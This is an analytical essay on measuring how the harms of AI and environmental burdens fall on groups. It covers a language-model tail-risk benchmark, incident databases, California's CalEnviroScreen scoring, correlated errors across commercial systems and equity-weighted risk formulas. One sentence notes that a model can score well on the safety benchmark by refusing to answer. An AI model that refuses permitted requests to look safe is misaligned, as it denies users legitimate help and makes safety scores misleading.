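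Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, calculated it for eleven models answering 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfair treatment, ethical problems and unreliable information. If *h* is the combined judges' score on one of these dimensions, the answer's total risk is

L = −Σ ln(1 − h)

with one term for each dimension. The logarithm makes very high scores count heavily. A single score of 0.5 adds 0.7 to the total, 0.9 adds 2.3 and 0.99 adds 4.6. The worst 5% are the 45 or so prompts with the highest totals for that model.

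| Model | Average risk | Average of worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.16 | 1.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 3.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.45 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 | 3.87 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.59 | 3.90 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 4.52 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.21 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.30 | 5.73 |
| Mistral Large | 1.32 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.97 | 7.93 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.15 | 8.40 |

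In the table, whenever one model's worst answers score twice as high as another's, its average is also much higher. This doesn't support the argument by Abhishek and colleagues that averages hide large differences in the worst answers, which they say can be more than twofold between models with similar averages. Ranking the models by their worst answers instead of average risk only swaps Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose confidence intervals overlap heavily. The ranking by worst answers also correlates at 0.98 with a ranking by a simpler measure, the mean of a 0-to-1 score for any kind of harm, so scoring the worst answers separately added almost nothing for choosing among these eleven models.

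The judges are a further weakness. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested. Dropping any one judge left the ranking nearly unchanged, but the study did not compare the judges' ratings with human ratings. A model can also score well by refusing to answer.

The main limitation for detecting a harm shift is that the worst 5% are prompts, not people. Each prompt counts equally, regardless of how many people would ask something like it or who they are. A model could avoid disastrous answers altogether and still give one group slightly bad advice on every question.

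A researcher can apply the same calculation to people instead, estimating each person's risk across all the questions they are likely to ask and then averaging the risk of the worst-off 5%. In the two-group example, the worst-off 5% all belong to the smaller group, so their average risk would rise from 2.0 to 3.0 per 1,000 while the overall average fell. The calculation would still miss a group whose risk rose from a low level but stayed outside the worst-off 5%.

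### Who appears in incident records

Records of past incidents involve real people, so they can suggest which groups to include in a test. Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *Why AI Harms Can't Be Fixed One Identity at a Time*, used a language model to identify 1,513 harmed subjects in 1,200 incidents. Age and political identity came up about as often as race and gender, which many risk assessments focus on. Harm was up to three times as high for certain combinations of characteristics: adolescent girls, lower-class people of colour and upper-class political elites. Political elites are not usually considered vulnerable, and their presence may partly reflect how much the press covers politicians.

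In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 1,331 incidents involving children. The most common type of harm to individual children was sexualisation (316 cases), compared with 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm. Many of the children had never used the system involved. In the Spanish town of Almendralejo, for example, pupils used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. A test covering only users would miss this kind of harm, just as it would miss harm to pedestrians.

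Jiao and colleagues attributed only 196 of the incidents mainly to the model's behaviour. They attributed 779 to how people designed, deployed or governed the product, and 297 to misuse. Two coders agreed only moderately on these causes, so the exact split is uncertain.

Like the incident figures cited earlier, these counts don't measure how common a harm is. Jiao and colleagues warn that the press favours sudden, shocking events over slow and private ones, such as a child becoming dependent on a chatbot. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that coverage of AI risks also varies by country and by a news outlet's political leaning. Media attention also moves between subjects over time, according to the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026). A group can therefore appear to be in growing danger because journalists have become more interested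 in it.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that a raw count of incidents combines: how many people are exposed, how often exposure leads to harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. Suppose reports of chatbots harming teenagers rise from 20 to 45 a year. If the number of teenage users and the chance that journalists report each case both grew by 50%, the risk to each teenager hasn't changed.

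An example from Mengesha and colleagues, about chatbots that encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it, shows that the number of entries in a database can be a poor measure of the number of cases. One database had two matching entries for 2024, each describing one person, and 12 for 2025. The researchers estimate that those 12 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few covered large numbers of users.

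They recommend estimating exposure and harm separately, then checking whether harm per exposure is rising or falling. If the plausible range for either estimate spans more than a factor of 100, they advise drawing no conclusion. A regulator could look for a harm shift by applying the same method to teenagers and adults separately. The regulator would need to know how many teenagers use each chatbot and how often, which companies rarely publish.

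## Screening for burdens that accumulate on the same people

When several AI systems affect the same group, each can pass its own trial by raising the group's risk only a tolerable amount, while their combined effect is severe. Suppose five systems each raise the risk of eviction in one group by 15%, and a regulator tolerates a rise of up to 20% from each. All five pass, but together they raise the group's risk by 75% if the increases add, or roughly double it if they multiply (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.0).

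A small rise in risk can also do more damage to people who already carry other burdens. If software wrongly stops a benefit payment, someone with savings can wait a few weeks, but someone who has just lost a job may miss the rent. The late payment may then count against them when the next landlord uses software to screen tenants.

Researchers have measured similar effects for pollution. *CalEnviroScreen 5.0* (August, Bangia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of postmenopausal women in which the link between fine-particle pollution and cardiovascular disease was 50% stronger in poorer neighbourhoods. It also cites a study in which lead exposure before birth harmed children's development most when their mothers were highly stressed.

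### How CalEnviroScreen works

Environmental regulators often assess one pollutant or source at a time, so a neighbourhood can have a freeway, a factory and a waste site that each meet the rules. CalEnviroScreen, which California first released in 2013, combines such burdens into a single score for each census tract, an area that typically has 2,500 to 8,000 residents. The state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA) maintains the tool and released version 5.0 in July 2026.

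The score uses 23 indicators in four components. The last column gives the average percentile for August and colleagues' example, a tract in Parlier, southeast of Fresno.

| Component | Indicators | Parlier |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures | Ozone, fine particles, children's lead risk from housing, diesel particles, drinking water contaminants, pesticides, toxic releases, traffic | 64.57 |
| Environmental effects | Cleanup sites, groundwater threats, hazardous waste, impaired waters, small air toxic sites, solid waste | 40.96 |
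| Sensitive populations | Asthma, cardiovascular disease, diabetes, low birth weight | 88.54 |
| Socioeconomic factors | Education, housing burden, linguistic isolation, poverty, unemployment | 81.27 |

The calculation has six steps:

1. Rank all the tracts on each indicator and convert the ranks to percentiles. The Parlier tract is at the 95th percentile for pesticides and the 15th for traffic. A tract where a hazard is absent scores zero for it, as this one does for impaired waters.
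2. Average the percentiles within each component, which gives the figures in the table.
3. Combine the first two components into a pollution burden score. Environmental effects count half as much as exposures, because they measure the presence of pollutants nearby and not people's contact with them. For Parlier, this gives (64.57 + 0.5 × 40.96) ÷ 1.5 = 56.70.
4. Average the other two components to get a population characteristics score: (88.54 + 81.27) ÷ 2 = 84.91.
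5. Divide each score by the highest in the state and multiply by 10, so that both run from 0 to 10. Pollution burden becomes 56.70 ÷ 82.39 × 10 = 6.88, and population characteristics become 84.91 ÷ 96.71 × 10 = 8.78.
6. Multiply the two: 6.88 × 8.78 = 60.41, out of a possible 100.

OEHHA then ranks the final scores. The Parlier tract is in the top 5% of the state, mainly because of its residents' poor health and poverty. Its pollution burden alone is less extreme.

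Version 5.0 kept the same formula but added two indicators, diabetes and small air toxic sites, which include gas stations, dry cleaners, and oil and gas wells. It also added six PFAS (a family of industrial chemicals) to the drinking water indicator and children's blood tests to the lead indicator. It now counts the largest hazardous waste facilities as affecting people up to 4 km away. New census boundaries raised the number of tracts from 8,035 to 9,106.

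### What the score leaves out

Alexeeff, Faust and colleagues, who developed the original method at OEHHA, describe it in *A Screening Method for Assessing Cumulative Impacts* (2012) as a way to rank places. They say it can't predict health risks or detect small changes within a community, so a score of 60.41 is not an estimate of anyone's risk.

Percentiles show how places rank, but not how much they differ. A tract at the 30th percentile for diesel particles does not necessarily have three times as much diesel pollution as one at the 10th. If pollution halved in every tract, the percentiles would stay the same.

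August and colleagues advise against using CalEnviroScreen for before-and-after comparisons or for assessing the effects of a proposed action. The tool can identify people who already carry heavy burdens, but analysts need other data to find out whether a change has shifted harm onto them.

A tract's score can also fall because its residents have changed. In one tract in Hunters Point, a San Francisco neighbourhood with a contaminated former naval shipyard, the population doubled within the same boundary between versions 4.0 and 5.0. OEHHA's *Responses to Major Comments on the CalEnviroScreen 5.0 Draft* (2026) says that wealthier people had probably moved into new housing, which lowered the population score, and accepts that long-term residents may be no better off. As described earlier, an average can improve because different people are counted, even if nobody's risk has fallen.

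Only 183 tracts, about 2% of the total, moved by more than 30 percentile points between the two versions, and the online map now flags sharp changes. Complaints about the Hunters Point tract also led OEHHA to discover that the draft had left out some diesel emissions and a large producer of hazardous waste. Residents could spot these errors because OEHHA publishes the data behind each score.

### Multiplying or adding

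Because OEHHA multiplies the pollution and population scores, an increase in pollution raises a tract's overall score more where people are more vulnerable. One extra point of pollution burden would add 8.78 to the Parlier tract's score, but only 2 to the score of a tract with a population score of 2. If OEHHA added the two scores instead, the extra point would raise both tracts' overall scores by the same amount.

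August and colleagues justify multiplying partly by citing studies like those on heart disease and lead. They also note that risk assessors already apply multipliers for sensitive people, since some people may be ten times as sensitive as others to certain chemicals. Third, they argue that multiplying spreads the scores over a wider range and so distinguishes places better. This third reason is weak because OEHHA converts the final scores to percentiles, which removes the extra spread.

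Whether OEHHA adds or multiplies the scores matters mainly for tracts where the pollution and population scores differ widely. Suppose one tract scores 10 for pollution and 2 for population, and another scores 6 for both. Adding gives both tracts 12, but multiplying gives 20 and 36, so the heavily polluted tract with healthier, better-off residents ranks far lower. The health studies support an adjustment in this direction but don't show how large it should be, because they measured the effects of particular pollutants and not how one average of percentiles should scale another.

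OEHHA averages the indicators within each component, which can hide a single severe problem. A tract with the worst pesticide exposure in California and a percentile of 50 on the other seven exposures would average only 56. August and colleagues defend averaging because they want to find places with many burdens, and Alexeeff and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a community with one very serious problem might not rank highly.

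### The omission of race

OEHHA's *About CalEnviroScreen* lists race and ethnicity among the factors in cumulative impacts, but none of the tool's 23 indicators measures them. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *How can the White House fix environmental injustice* (2022) attributes the omission to Proposition 209, a 1996 ballot measure against affirmative action that legally barred the state from considering race when directing climate investments.

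The score still reflects much of the racial pattern. The same article cites a state analysis in which the median score for Black and Latino Californians was twice that for white residents. The indicators can miss burdens that race predicts but income, health and pollution data don't, such as discrimination against people who are neither poor nor ill. Outside researchers who audited the score found that the choice of indicators also affects racial groups differently.

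### How modelling choices move money

California uses CalEnviroScreen to allocate money, so the tool can itself shift burdens between groups. Tracts in the top 25% qualify as "disadvantaged communities", and the state earmarks a quarter of its carbon market proceeds for them.

*Potential for allocative harm in an environmental justice data tool* (Huynh, Chin and colleagues, 2023) estimated that designation raised a tract's funding by 104% (95% confidence interval 62% to 145%). The increase totaled $2.08 billion over four years for 2,007 tracts, or about $1 million each.

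They then recalculated version 4.0 using other reasonable health measures and other reasonable ways of putting indicators on a common scale and combining them. Across these alternatives, 16.1% of all tracts could gain or lose designation. Replacing percentiles with z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a tract is from the average, by itself changed the designation of 5.3% of tracts.

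There is no correct list of tracts to compare against, so a change in designation under another model doesn't prove that a tract was misclassified. A tract at the 75th percentile, the cutoff for funding, could move by 44 percentiles depending on the model. At the 95th percentile the range was 18, so a tract there would qualify under nearly all the alternatives. The tool is therefore reliable for finding the most burdened tracts, but not for deciding which tracts near the cutoff should qualify.

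Each version also favours different people:

- Huynh and colleagues built an alternative that gave more credit for extreme levels of pollution and included more health conditions. It designated more tracts with many people of colour in poverty, but fewer tracts with many people of colour overall.
- Adding conditions such as cancer or kidney disease would cost some tracts with large Black populations their designation. Low birth weight disproportionately affects Black infants, and extra indicators dilute its influence.
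- The asthma indicator counts emergency room visits, which may understate breathing problems among immigrants who use emergency rooms less. Replacing it with survey data on chronic lung disease increased designation of tracts where at least 30% of residents were born abroad.

Version 5.0 made a change of the second kind. Adding diabetes cut low birth weight's share of the population score from a sixth to an eighth. Some mainly Black neighbourhoods could rank lower as a result, unless they also rank high for diabetes.

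Someone inside the agency could exploit this flexibility. Huynh and colleagues searched for the settings that most helped or hurt one political party, and could raise the measure of how far the model favoured that party by 39% or lower it by 34%. They did not find that anyone had done this.

Even ordinary revisions can greatly affect places near the cutoff. Reyes-Velarde (2026), in *New CalEnviroScreen tool leaves Bay Area communities behind*, reports that six tracts in San Francisco's Chinatown and Tenderloin neighbourhoods were in the top 25% in the January draft of version 5.0 but not in July's final version.

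Huynh and colleagues' main remedy is to designate any tract that qualifies under at least one of several models. California had already done this in 2022 by accepting designations from two versions of the tool, which cut the share of tracts whose status depended on modelling choices by 40.7%. Adding the researchers' alternative as a third model would cut it by 71.0%. But one additional model would also increase the number of designated tracts by about 10%, so each would receive about 9% less money on average if the total stayed fixed.

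They also suggest averaging several models, replacing the single cutoff with tiers of funding, or holding a lottery weighted by scores and uncertainty. An outside committee of experts and local leaders could look for ethical problems the agency missed. California seems likely to continue with the first approach. CalEPA's *California releases CalEnviroScreen 5.0 to identify and prioritize pollution-burdened communities* (2026) proposed that tracts designated in 2022 keep their status.

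### A law under which cumulative burden can block a permit

New Jersey goes further than allocating money. Its Environmental Justice Law of 2020 covers eight types of facility, including landfills, scrap metal yards and major sources of air pollution. The law applies in "overburdened communities", which are small census areas where at least 35% of households have low incomes, at least 40% of residents identify as minority or as members of a state-recognised tribe, or at least 40% of households have limited English. Unlike CalEnviroScreen, the law uses race explicitly.

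A company that wants to open a facility in such a community must assess its effects and hold a public hearing there. The state must refuse the permit if the facility would cause or contribute to cumulative burdens higher than those in other communities, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest. The state can therefore refuse a plant with modest emissions because of the burdens its neighbours already bear. If an existing facility wants to expand or to renew a major air permit, the state can impose conditions but can't refuse.

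A net benefit to the wider economy doesn't exempt a business from this rule. According to the trade publication ESG Dive, an appeals court held this in January 2026, when it upheld the rules that implement the law.

In *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*, Antzoulis (2026) explains that the court agreed in July to hear a further challenge to the rules from industry and labour groups. It will consider whether the rules can cover facilities in unpopulated areas next to an overburdened community, and whether the state can treat a long-running business as new if it lacked a required approval. It will also review the pollution-control standard and the official mapping tool. As of September 2026, the rules remained in force during the appeal, and the parts not under review will stay in place whatever the court decides.

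The law covers industrial facilities, not software, but it shows that a legislature can make existing burdens a reason to refuse something that might be acceptable elsewhere.

### Cases that every model gets wrong

AI errors can also accumulate on the same people. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani et al., 2023) gives the example of three companies each choosing among the same ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two. If all three reject the same two, those candidates have no job offer. If no candidate is rejected twice, everyone has at least two offers. Every company has an error rate of 20% in both cases, so auditing each company separately would not reveal the difference.

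Toups and colleagues tested which pattern is closer to reality using records of commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Other researchers had run the systems on three tasks between 2020 and 2022, giving the three systems for each task the same sets of images, recordings or texts. Toups and colleagues counted the cases that all three systems for a task got wrong, which they call systemic failures.

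They compared this count with what would happen if the systems' errors were independent. In that case, the chance that all three fail is the product of their error rates. For systems with error rates of 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%, it is 0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472, or about 2.7%. The table shows four of the 11 datasets, with the independent figures calculated in the same way:

| Task and dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, observed |
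|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (AFNET) | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 3.2% | 17.8% |
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Spoken commands (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment in text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

In all 11 datasets, the systems failed on the same cases more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In most of them, when the most accurate system failed on a case, both of the others also failed roughly half the time, so switching to another provider would often not have helped.

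Improving one system did little for these cases. On average, they made up 27% of the errors that a system could have corrected but only 10% of those it did correct. Amazon's sentiment system, for example, made 303 fewer errors on 12,000 texts in 2021 than in 2020. It corrected 78 texts that both rivals got wrong, but it also made new errors on 78 others that both rivals got wrong. These negative flips left all three systems wrong on texts that Amazon's alone had handled correctly.

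Independent failure is a useful baseline but not a realistic target, because some cases are harder for every system. Toups and colleagues found that systems failed together more often on faces whose emotion people also disagreed about, although they sometimes failed together on clear images too. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. Shared training data or components could also make systems fail together, but the companies disclosed too little for the researchers to test this. Whatever the cause, a person whom every system fails has no other system to use instead.

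Toups and colleagues also examined whether shared failures fall more heavily on one group. They used 656 images of skin lesions, which two AI models and two dermatologists had classified as benign or malignant. Both models misclassified the same image 8.2 percentage points more often than expected if their errors were independent when the skin was darkest, and 1.5 points less often than expected when it was lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

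This result is a warning sign, but it isn't strong evidence about medical AI in general. If the three skin-tone groups were about the same size, 8.2 points is only about 18 images. The dermatologists' results also overlapped more than the models' did for every skin tone, so a second opinion from another doctor might help less than patients expect.

The commercial results are also limited because they count images, recordings and texts rather than people, and nobody knows how many people would have needed all three systems. The systems are several years old and today's models make far fewer errors, but greater accuracy does not by itself spread the remaining errors more evenly.

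### Adapting the screen to AI systems

*Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems* (2023) argues that people who audit algorithms should learn from the environmental justice movement's work on how society distributes risk, whose experiences it recognises and who gets a say in decisions. The paper's argument is conceptual. The procedure below illustrates how an analyst could apply California's scoring method to AI, but it is not an established test.

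Suppose a county of 100,000 people uses software to detect benefit fraud, and most local landlords use software to screen tenants. The hospital now wants to replace its nurse phone line with a chatbot.

The analyst first lists every system that affects residents, including systems they never chose to use. The list should cover the human services that a new system would replace, because these make errors too.

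The second step is to estimate existing burden, meaning the number of harmful errors each group already experiences in a year from everything on the list. The third is to score susceptibility, or how much damage a typical error does to someone in the group. A person with no savings, no doctor or nobody to help with an appeal would score higher. Multiplying burden by susceptibility, as in CalEnviroScreen, gives a ranking of groups.

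Finally, the analyst measures how the new system would change each group's errors:

| Group | People | Errors per 1,000 now | Susceptibility | Burden × susceptibility | Change with chatbot, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most residents | 70,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 | −4 |
| Older people living alone | 20,000 | 20 | 2 | 40 | −2 |
| People with limited English | 10,000 | 60 | 1.5 | 90 | +3 |

The chatbot lowers the county's total from 1,700 errors a year to 1,410, but it adds 30 errors in the group that already ranks highest, so the screen flags it for closer examination. If those 30 errors had fallen on most residents instead, their rate would have risen by only about 0.4 per 1,000, from a much lower starting point.

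The table uses error rates instead of percentiles because the analyst needs the size of the change. As with trial margins, a limit set as a percentage would allow a larger increase in harm where the burden is already greater. Three extra errors per 1,000 are a 5% rise for people with limited English but would be a 30% rise for most residents.

The susceptibility scores are judgements, and Huynh and colleagues' audit shows how much such choices can matter. If the analyst scored older people living alone at 5 instead of 2, they would rank first, with 100. The safest approach is to try several plausible sets of scores and flag any group that ranks near the top under at least one. In this example, the analyst would flag the chatbot under every set, because older people gain from it and people with limited English lose.

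Group rates also can't show whether errors repeatedly affect the same people. The 600 errors a year among people with limited English might affect 600 people once each, or 200 people three times each. To tell these apart, the analyst would need a table with one row per person and one column per system, like the one Toups and colleagues made for images and texts.

The county would also have to decide in advance how to respond to a flag. As New Jersey's law suggests, it could refuse a new system that adds to an already higher burden unless there is a compelling reason to allow it. Or it could take the milder step of requiring changes. For example, if the hospital kept the nurse line for people with limited English and used the chatbot for everyone else, the county's total would fall to 1,380, lower than with the chatbot alone.

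The hardest part is getting the data, because the landlords, the hospital and the benefits office each see only their own errors, and none is responsible for the total. Toups and colleagues suggest that policymakers set up ways to monitor results across companies. Until records can be linked, a regulator could run the same test cases through every system of a given type and count how often all of them fail the same kind of person.

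## Weighting risk by who bears it

In the two-group example, the system avoids 360 harms a year in the larger group and adds 100 in the smaller. Suppose each harm to the smaller group counts *w* times as much as a harm to the larger group. The system does more good than bad as long as 100*w* is less than 360, so the break-even weight is 3.6. The same figure came up earlier for people who think causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one, but here the weight depends on who suffers the harm, not on what caused it.

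An analyst can calculate a break-even weight without first deciding what the right weight is. *Using Cost-Effectiveness Analysis to Address Health Equity Concerns* recommends the same reasoning for health programmes that are good value but harm equity. The analyst works out how much decision makers would have to care about equity to reject the programme, and the decision makers judge whether they care that much.

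The hospital chatbot in the county example avoids 320 errors and adds 30 among people with limited English, so its break-even weight is about 10.7. Most people would probably not weight errors in that group so heavily. The updated chatbot that gave better advice to most users and worse advice to the most vulnerable has a break-even weight of 6.6.

The result depends on the baseline. Compared with the retuned version of the system, the new one avoids only 135 harms and adds 110, so the break-even weight drops from 3.6 to 1.2. The result also depends on how precisely researchers have measured the smaller group's loss. In the trial with 22,500 members of that group per arm, the confidence interval for the rise in harm ran from about 0.1 to 1.9 per 1,000, so the break-even weight could be anywhere from about 1.9 to more than 35, even if the larger group's gain is known exactly.

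Weighting by group also creates a sharp cutoff. Someone just inside the group counts 3.6 times as much as someone just outside, even if their risks are nearly the same. The alternative is to let the weight rise smoothly with a person's risk.

### The equally distributed equivalent

Economists who study income inequality often use the equally distributed equivalent (EDE), the income that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual unequal distribution. If one person earns $10,000 and another $30,000, the average is $20,000, but someone who dislikes inequality might think $15,000 each would be just as good.

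For harms, the EDE is the level of risk that, if everyone bore it equally, would be as bad as the actual distribution. It should be above the average, because inequality makes a given amount of harm worse. *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups* (Sheriff and Maguire, 2013) explains the idea with a version of the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". A cautious person has to choose which of several groups to join, knowing how risk is distributed in each but not which place she would get. The EDE measures how bad each group looks to her.

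The best-known way to calculate an EDE for income comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson:

EDE = [mean of x^(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − α))

Here *x* is each person's income and *α* is aversion to inequality. When *α* is 0, the EDE is the ordinary average. When *α* is 2, the formula gives the $15,000 in the example above. As *α* grows, the EDE approaches the poorest person's income.

### Why the income formula fails for harms

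If an analyst puts risks into this formula instead of incomes, it gives the most weight to the people with the lowest values of *x*, who are now the safest. In the two-group example, this makes the harm shift look better than it does in the plain average:

| Measure | Without the system | With the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk per 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.84 | −24% |
| Atkinson EDE, α = 2 | 1.05 | 0.65 | −38% |
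| Atkinson EDE, α extremely high | 1.0 | 0.6 | −40% |

Someone who cared enormously about inequality would end up looking only at the larger group.

Many analysts use Atkinson's formula only to measure inequality, and report average risk separately. The Atkinson index, 1 − EDE/average, rises in this example from 0.04 to 0.22. But it is most sensitive to differences among people at low risk, when it should be most sensitive to those at high risk. Suppose four people have risks of 1, 2, 5 and 6 per 1,000. Evening out the two lowest risks to 1.5 each lowers the index (with α = 2) from 0.388 to 0.328. Evening out the two highest to 5.5 each lowers it only to 0.387.

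Levy and colleagues chose the Atkinson index as the best single indicator for pollution rules. Among other things, it falls when risk moves from high-risk to low-risk people, and an analyst can split it into inequality within groups and between them. They wanted to plot inequality against total health benefit, so that a policymaker could discard any option that did worse than another on both. Sheriff and Maguire reply that this doesn't avoid a value judgement, because an index that ranks distributions with the same average already implies a way of trading average risk against inequality. Anyone who dislikes that trade-off, they argue, shouldn't use the index.

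Two possible repairs to the index work poorly. The first applies it to the chance of avoiding harm, which is a good thing, like income. In the two-group example nearly everyone avoids harm, so the index is almost exactly zero and hides the problem, much as the four-fifths rule did. The second applies it to the reciprocal of each risk. Sheriff and Maguire show that when α is below 2, this treats a more equal distribution of harm as worse.

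Their own repair changes the sign of α:

EDE = [mean of x^(1 + α)]^(1/(1 + α))

This measure gives the most weight to the highest risks. By this measure, the harm shift in the two-group example is an improvement when α is below about 1.1. The formula works only if every outcome is a harm, so an analyst can't use it for a mixture of gains and losses.

### The Kolm-Pollak measure

Sheriff and Maguire also recommend a less common formula, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, which handles gains and losses alike. For harms it is

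EDE = (1/k) × ln(mean of e^(kx))

where *x* is a person's risk and *k* is aversion to inequality. (Sheriff and Maguire enter harms as negative numbers, so their version has extra minus signs.) When *k* is close to zero, the EDE is the average risk. When *k* is very large, the EDE is the risk of the worst-off person.

For the two-group example, measure *x* in harms per 1,000 and set *k* to 0.5. Without the system, the mean of e^(kx) is

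0.9 × e^0.5 + 0.1 × e^1.0 = 0.9 × 1.649 + 0.1 × 2.718 = 1.756

The natural logarithm of 1.756 is 0.563, and dividing by 0.5 gives an EDE of 1.126. With the system, the mean is

0.9 × e^0.3 + 0.1 × e^1.5 = 0.9 × 1.350 + 0.1 × 4.482 = 1.663

which gives an EDE of 1.017. The system still looks like an improvement, but a much smaller one than the fall from 1.10 to 0.84 in the average. With a higher *k*, the verdict reverses:

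| k | EDE without the system | EDE with the system | Weight on a harm to the smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.100 | 0.840 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.126 | 1.017 | 2.4 |
| 0.74 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1.159 | 1.294 | 5.7 |
| Very large | 2.0 | 3.0 | No limit |

The last column shows the average weight given to each harm added in the smaller group, relative to each harm avoided in the larger group. The verdict reverses near *k* = 0.74 because this weight reaches its break-even value of 3.6 there.

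The Kolm-Pollak measure gives consistent answers whether an analyst counts people harmed or people unharmed, since adding the same amount to everyone's outcome adds that amount to the equally distributed equivalent (EDE).

The EDE has a serious limitation for detecting harm shifts, though, because it depends only on how many people face each level of risk, not on which people they are. Suppose one group's risk falls from 2.0 to 1.0 while the risk of another group of the same size rises from 1.0 to 2.0. The EDE stays the same for any value of *k*, although half the people now face twice their previous risk. An analyst therefore has to compare each group with its own baseline first, and use the EDE only to judge the overall result.

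### Choosing k

The right value of *k* depends on the units of risk, so readers can't interpret a reported *k* without knowing them. If an analyst measures risk per 10,000 people instead of per 1,000, every *x* is ten times as large and *k* must be a tenth as large. An analyst who kept *k* at 0.5 would calculate that the EDE rises from 15.5 to 25.4 per 10,000, and would reject a system they had favoured using the same *k* with risk measured per 1,000.

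The easiest way for a regulator to choose *k* is to decide how much more an increase in risk should count for someone already at higher risk. A small increase for someone at 2.0 per 1,000 counts e^*k* times as much as the same increase for someone at 1.0. If the regulator thinks it should count twice as much, *k* is 0.69 and the system in the example just passes, but at two and a half times as much, *k* is 0.92 and the system fails.

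Sheriff and Maguire instead borrow α from research on income and convert it to the *k* that matches it most closely:

k = α × (sum of x) / (sum of x²)

The sums cover everyone under all the options, so each option gets the same *k*. Sheriff and Maguire note that the US Census Bureau often reports income inequality with α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. In the two-group example, these correspond to *k* values of about 0.19, 0.38 and 0.58, and the system passes with all three. But people may not feel the same way about unequal injuries as about unequal incomes, and Sheriff and Maguire call for research on this.

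Health economists have asked members of the public whether they would give up some total health to have it shared more equally. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* cites a review which found that most respondents would. *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England* estimates the English public's aversion to health inequality at 10.95 on Atkinson's scale and 0.15 on Kolm's.

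These numbers concern years of healthy life, so an analyst can't put 0.15 into the formula for harms per 1,000. But they imply weights for groups whose lifetime health differs. Suppose the larger group can expect 70 years of healthy life and the smaller group 62, and every harm takes the same amount of health from its victim. The Atkinson value gives the smaller group a weight of (70/62)^10.95, or about 3.8. The Kolm value gives e^(0.15 × 8), or about 3.3. The break-even weight of 3.6 lies between them, so an analyst using the same survey would reject the system with the Atkinson formula and accept it with the Kolm formula.

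The way researchers measure health can matter even more. *The Apparent Discrepancy Between Social Inequality in Disability-Free and Quality-Adjusted Life Expectancy* calculated weights for the most deprived group in a population relative to the least deprived. With Atkinson inequality aversion set at 10, the weight was 4.79 when health was measured by a detailed questionnaire and 21.69 when it was measured by whether people were in good health. With aversion set at 1, the choice of measure made little difference.

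The value may also differ between countries. *The Conventional Cost‐Effectiveness and Distributional Cost‐Effectiveness of Semaglutide for Obesity Treatment* notes that there is no established value for the United States and that earlier research suggests 0.5 to 3.0. For the groups with 70 and 62 healthy years, that range gives weights of only 1.06 to 1.44, far below the weight needed to reject the system.

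### Ranking people by disadvantage

The formulas above give extra weight to people at high risk, whoever they are. If the smaller group in the example consisted of wealthy people with a dangerous hobby, every EDE would be unchanged. An analyst who cares whether harm falls on people who are already disadvantaged needs a measure that also accounts for disadvantage.

The concentration index ranks people from the most to the least disadvantaged, usually by income, and compares their share of the harm with their share of the population. It is zero when harm is unrelated to disadvantage, negative when disadvantaged people bear more than their share, and positive when they bear less. With only two groups, it equals the disadvantaged group's share of the population minus its share of the harm.

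Suppose the smaller group, 10% of the population, is the disadvantaged one. Without the system, it suffers 200 of the 1,100 harms, so the index is 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08. With the system, it suffers 300 of 840, and the index falls to −0.26. If the smaller group were the wealthy one, the index would rise from +0.08 to +0.26. The Gini coefficient, which is calculated by ranking people by the harm itself, would rise from 0.08 to 0.26 in both cases.

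Like a risk ratio, the concentration index can't distinguish a harm shift from an unequal gain. In the earlier case where both groups gained and the ratio between their risks rose from 2 to 5, the smaller group ended with 150 of 420 harms, the same share as in the harm shift, so the index is again −0.26.

Analysts can combine the index with the average by multiplying average risk by (1 − index), which gives 1.19 without the system and 1.06 with it. This looks like an improvement because the method weights people by rank, from 2 for the most disadvantaged person to 0 for the least disadvantaged. On average, a harm to the smaller group counts only 2.1 times as much as one to the larger, a weight that analysts choose by using this method, perhaps without noticing.

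In real data, measures that ignore group identity can be a poor guide to who bears a risk. Boyce, Zwickl and Ash (2016), in *Measuring environmental inequality*, compared exposure to industrial air pollution across the 50 US states. States with a high Gini coefficient for exposure tended, if anything, to have smaller gaps between ethnic minorities and white people (a rank correlation of −0.32). Ohio had a relatively low Gini coefficient but a relatively high ratio of minority to white exposure, while Virginia had the reverse.

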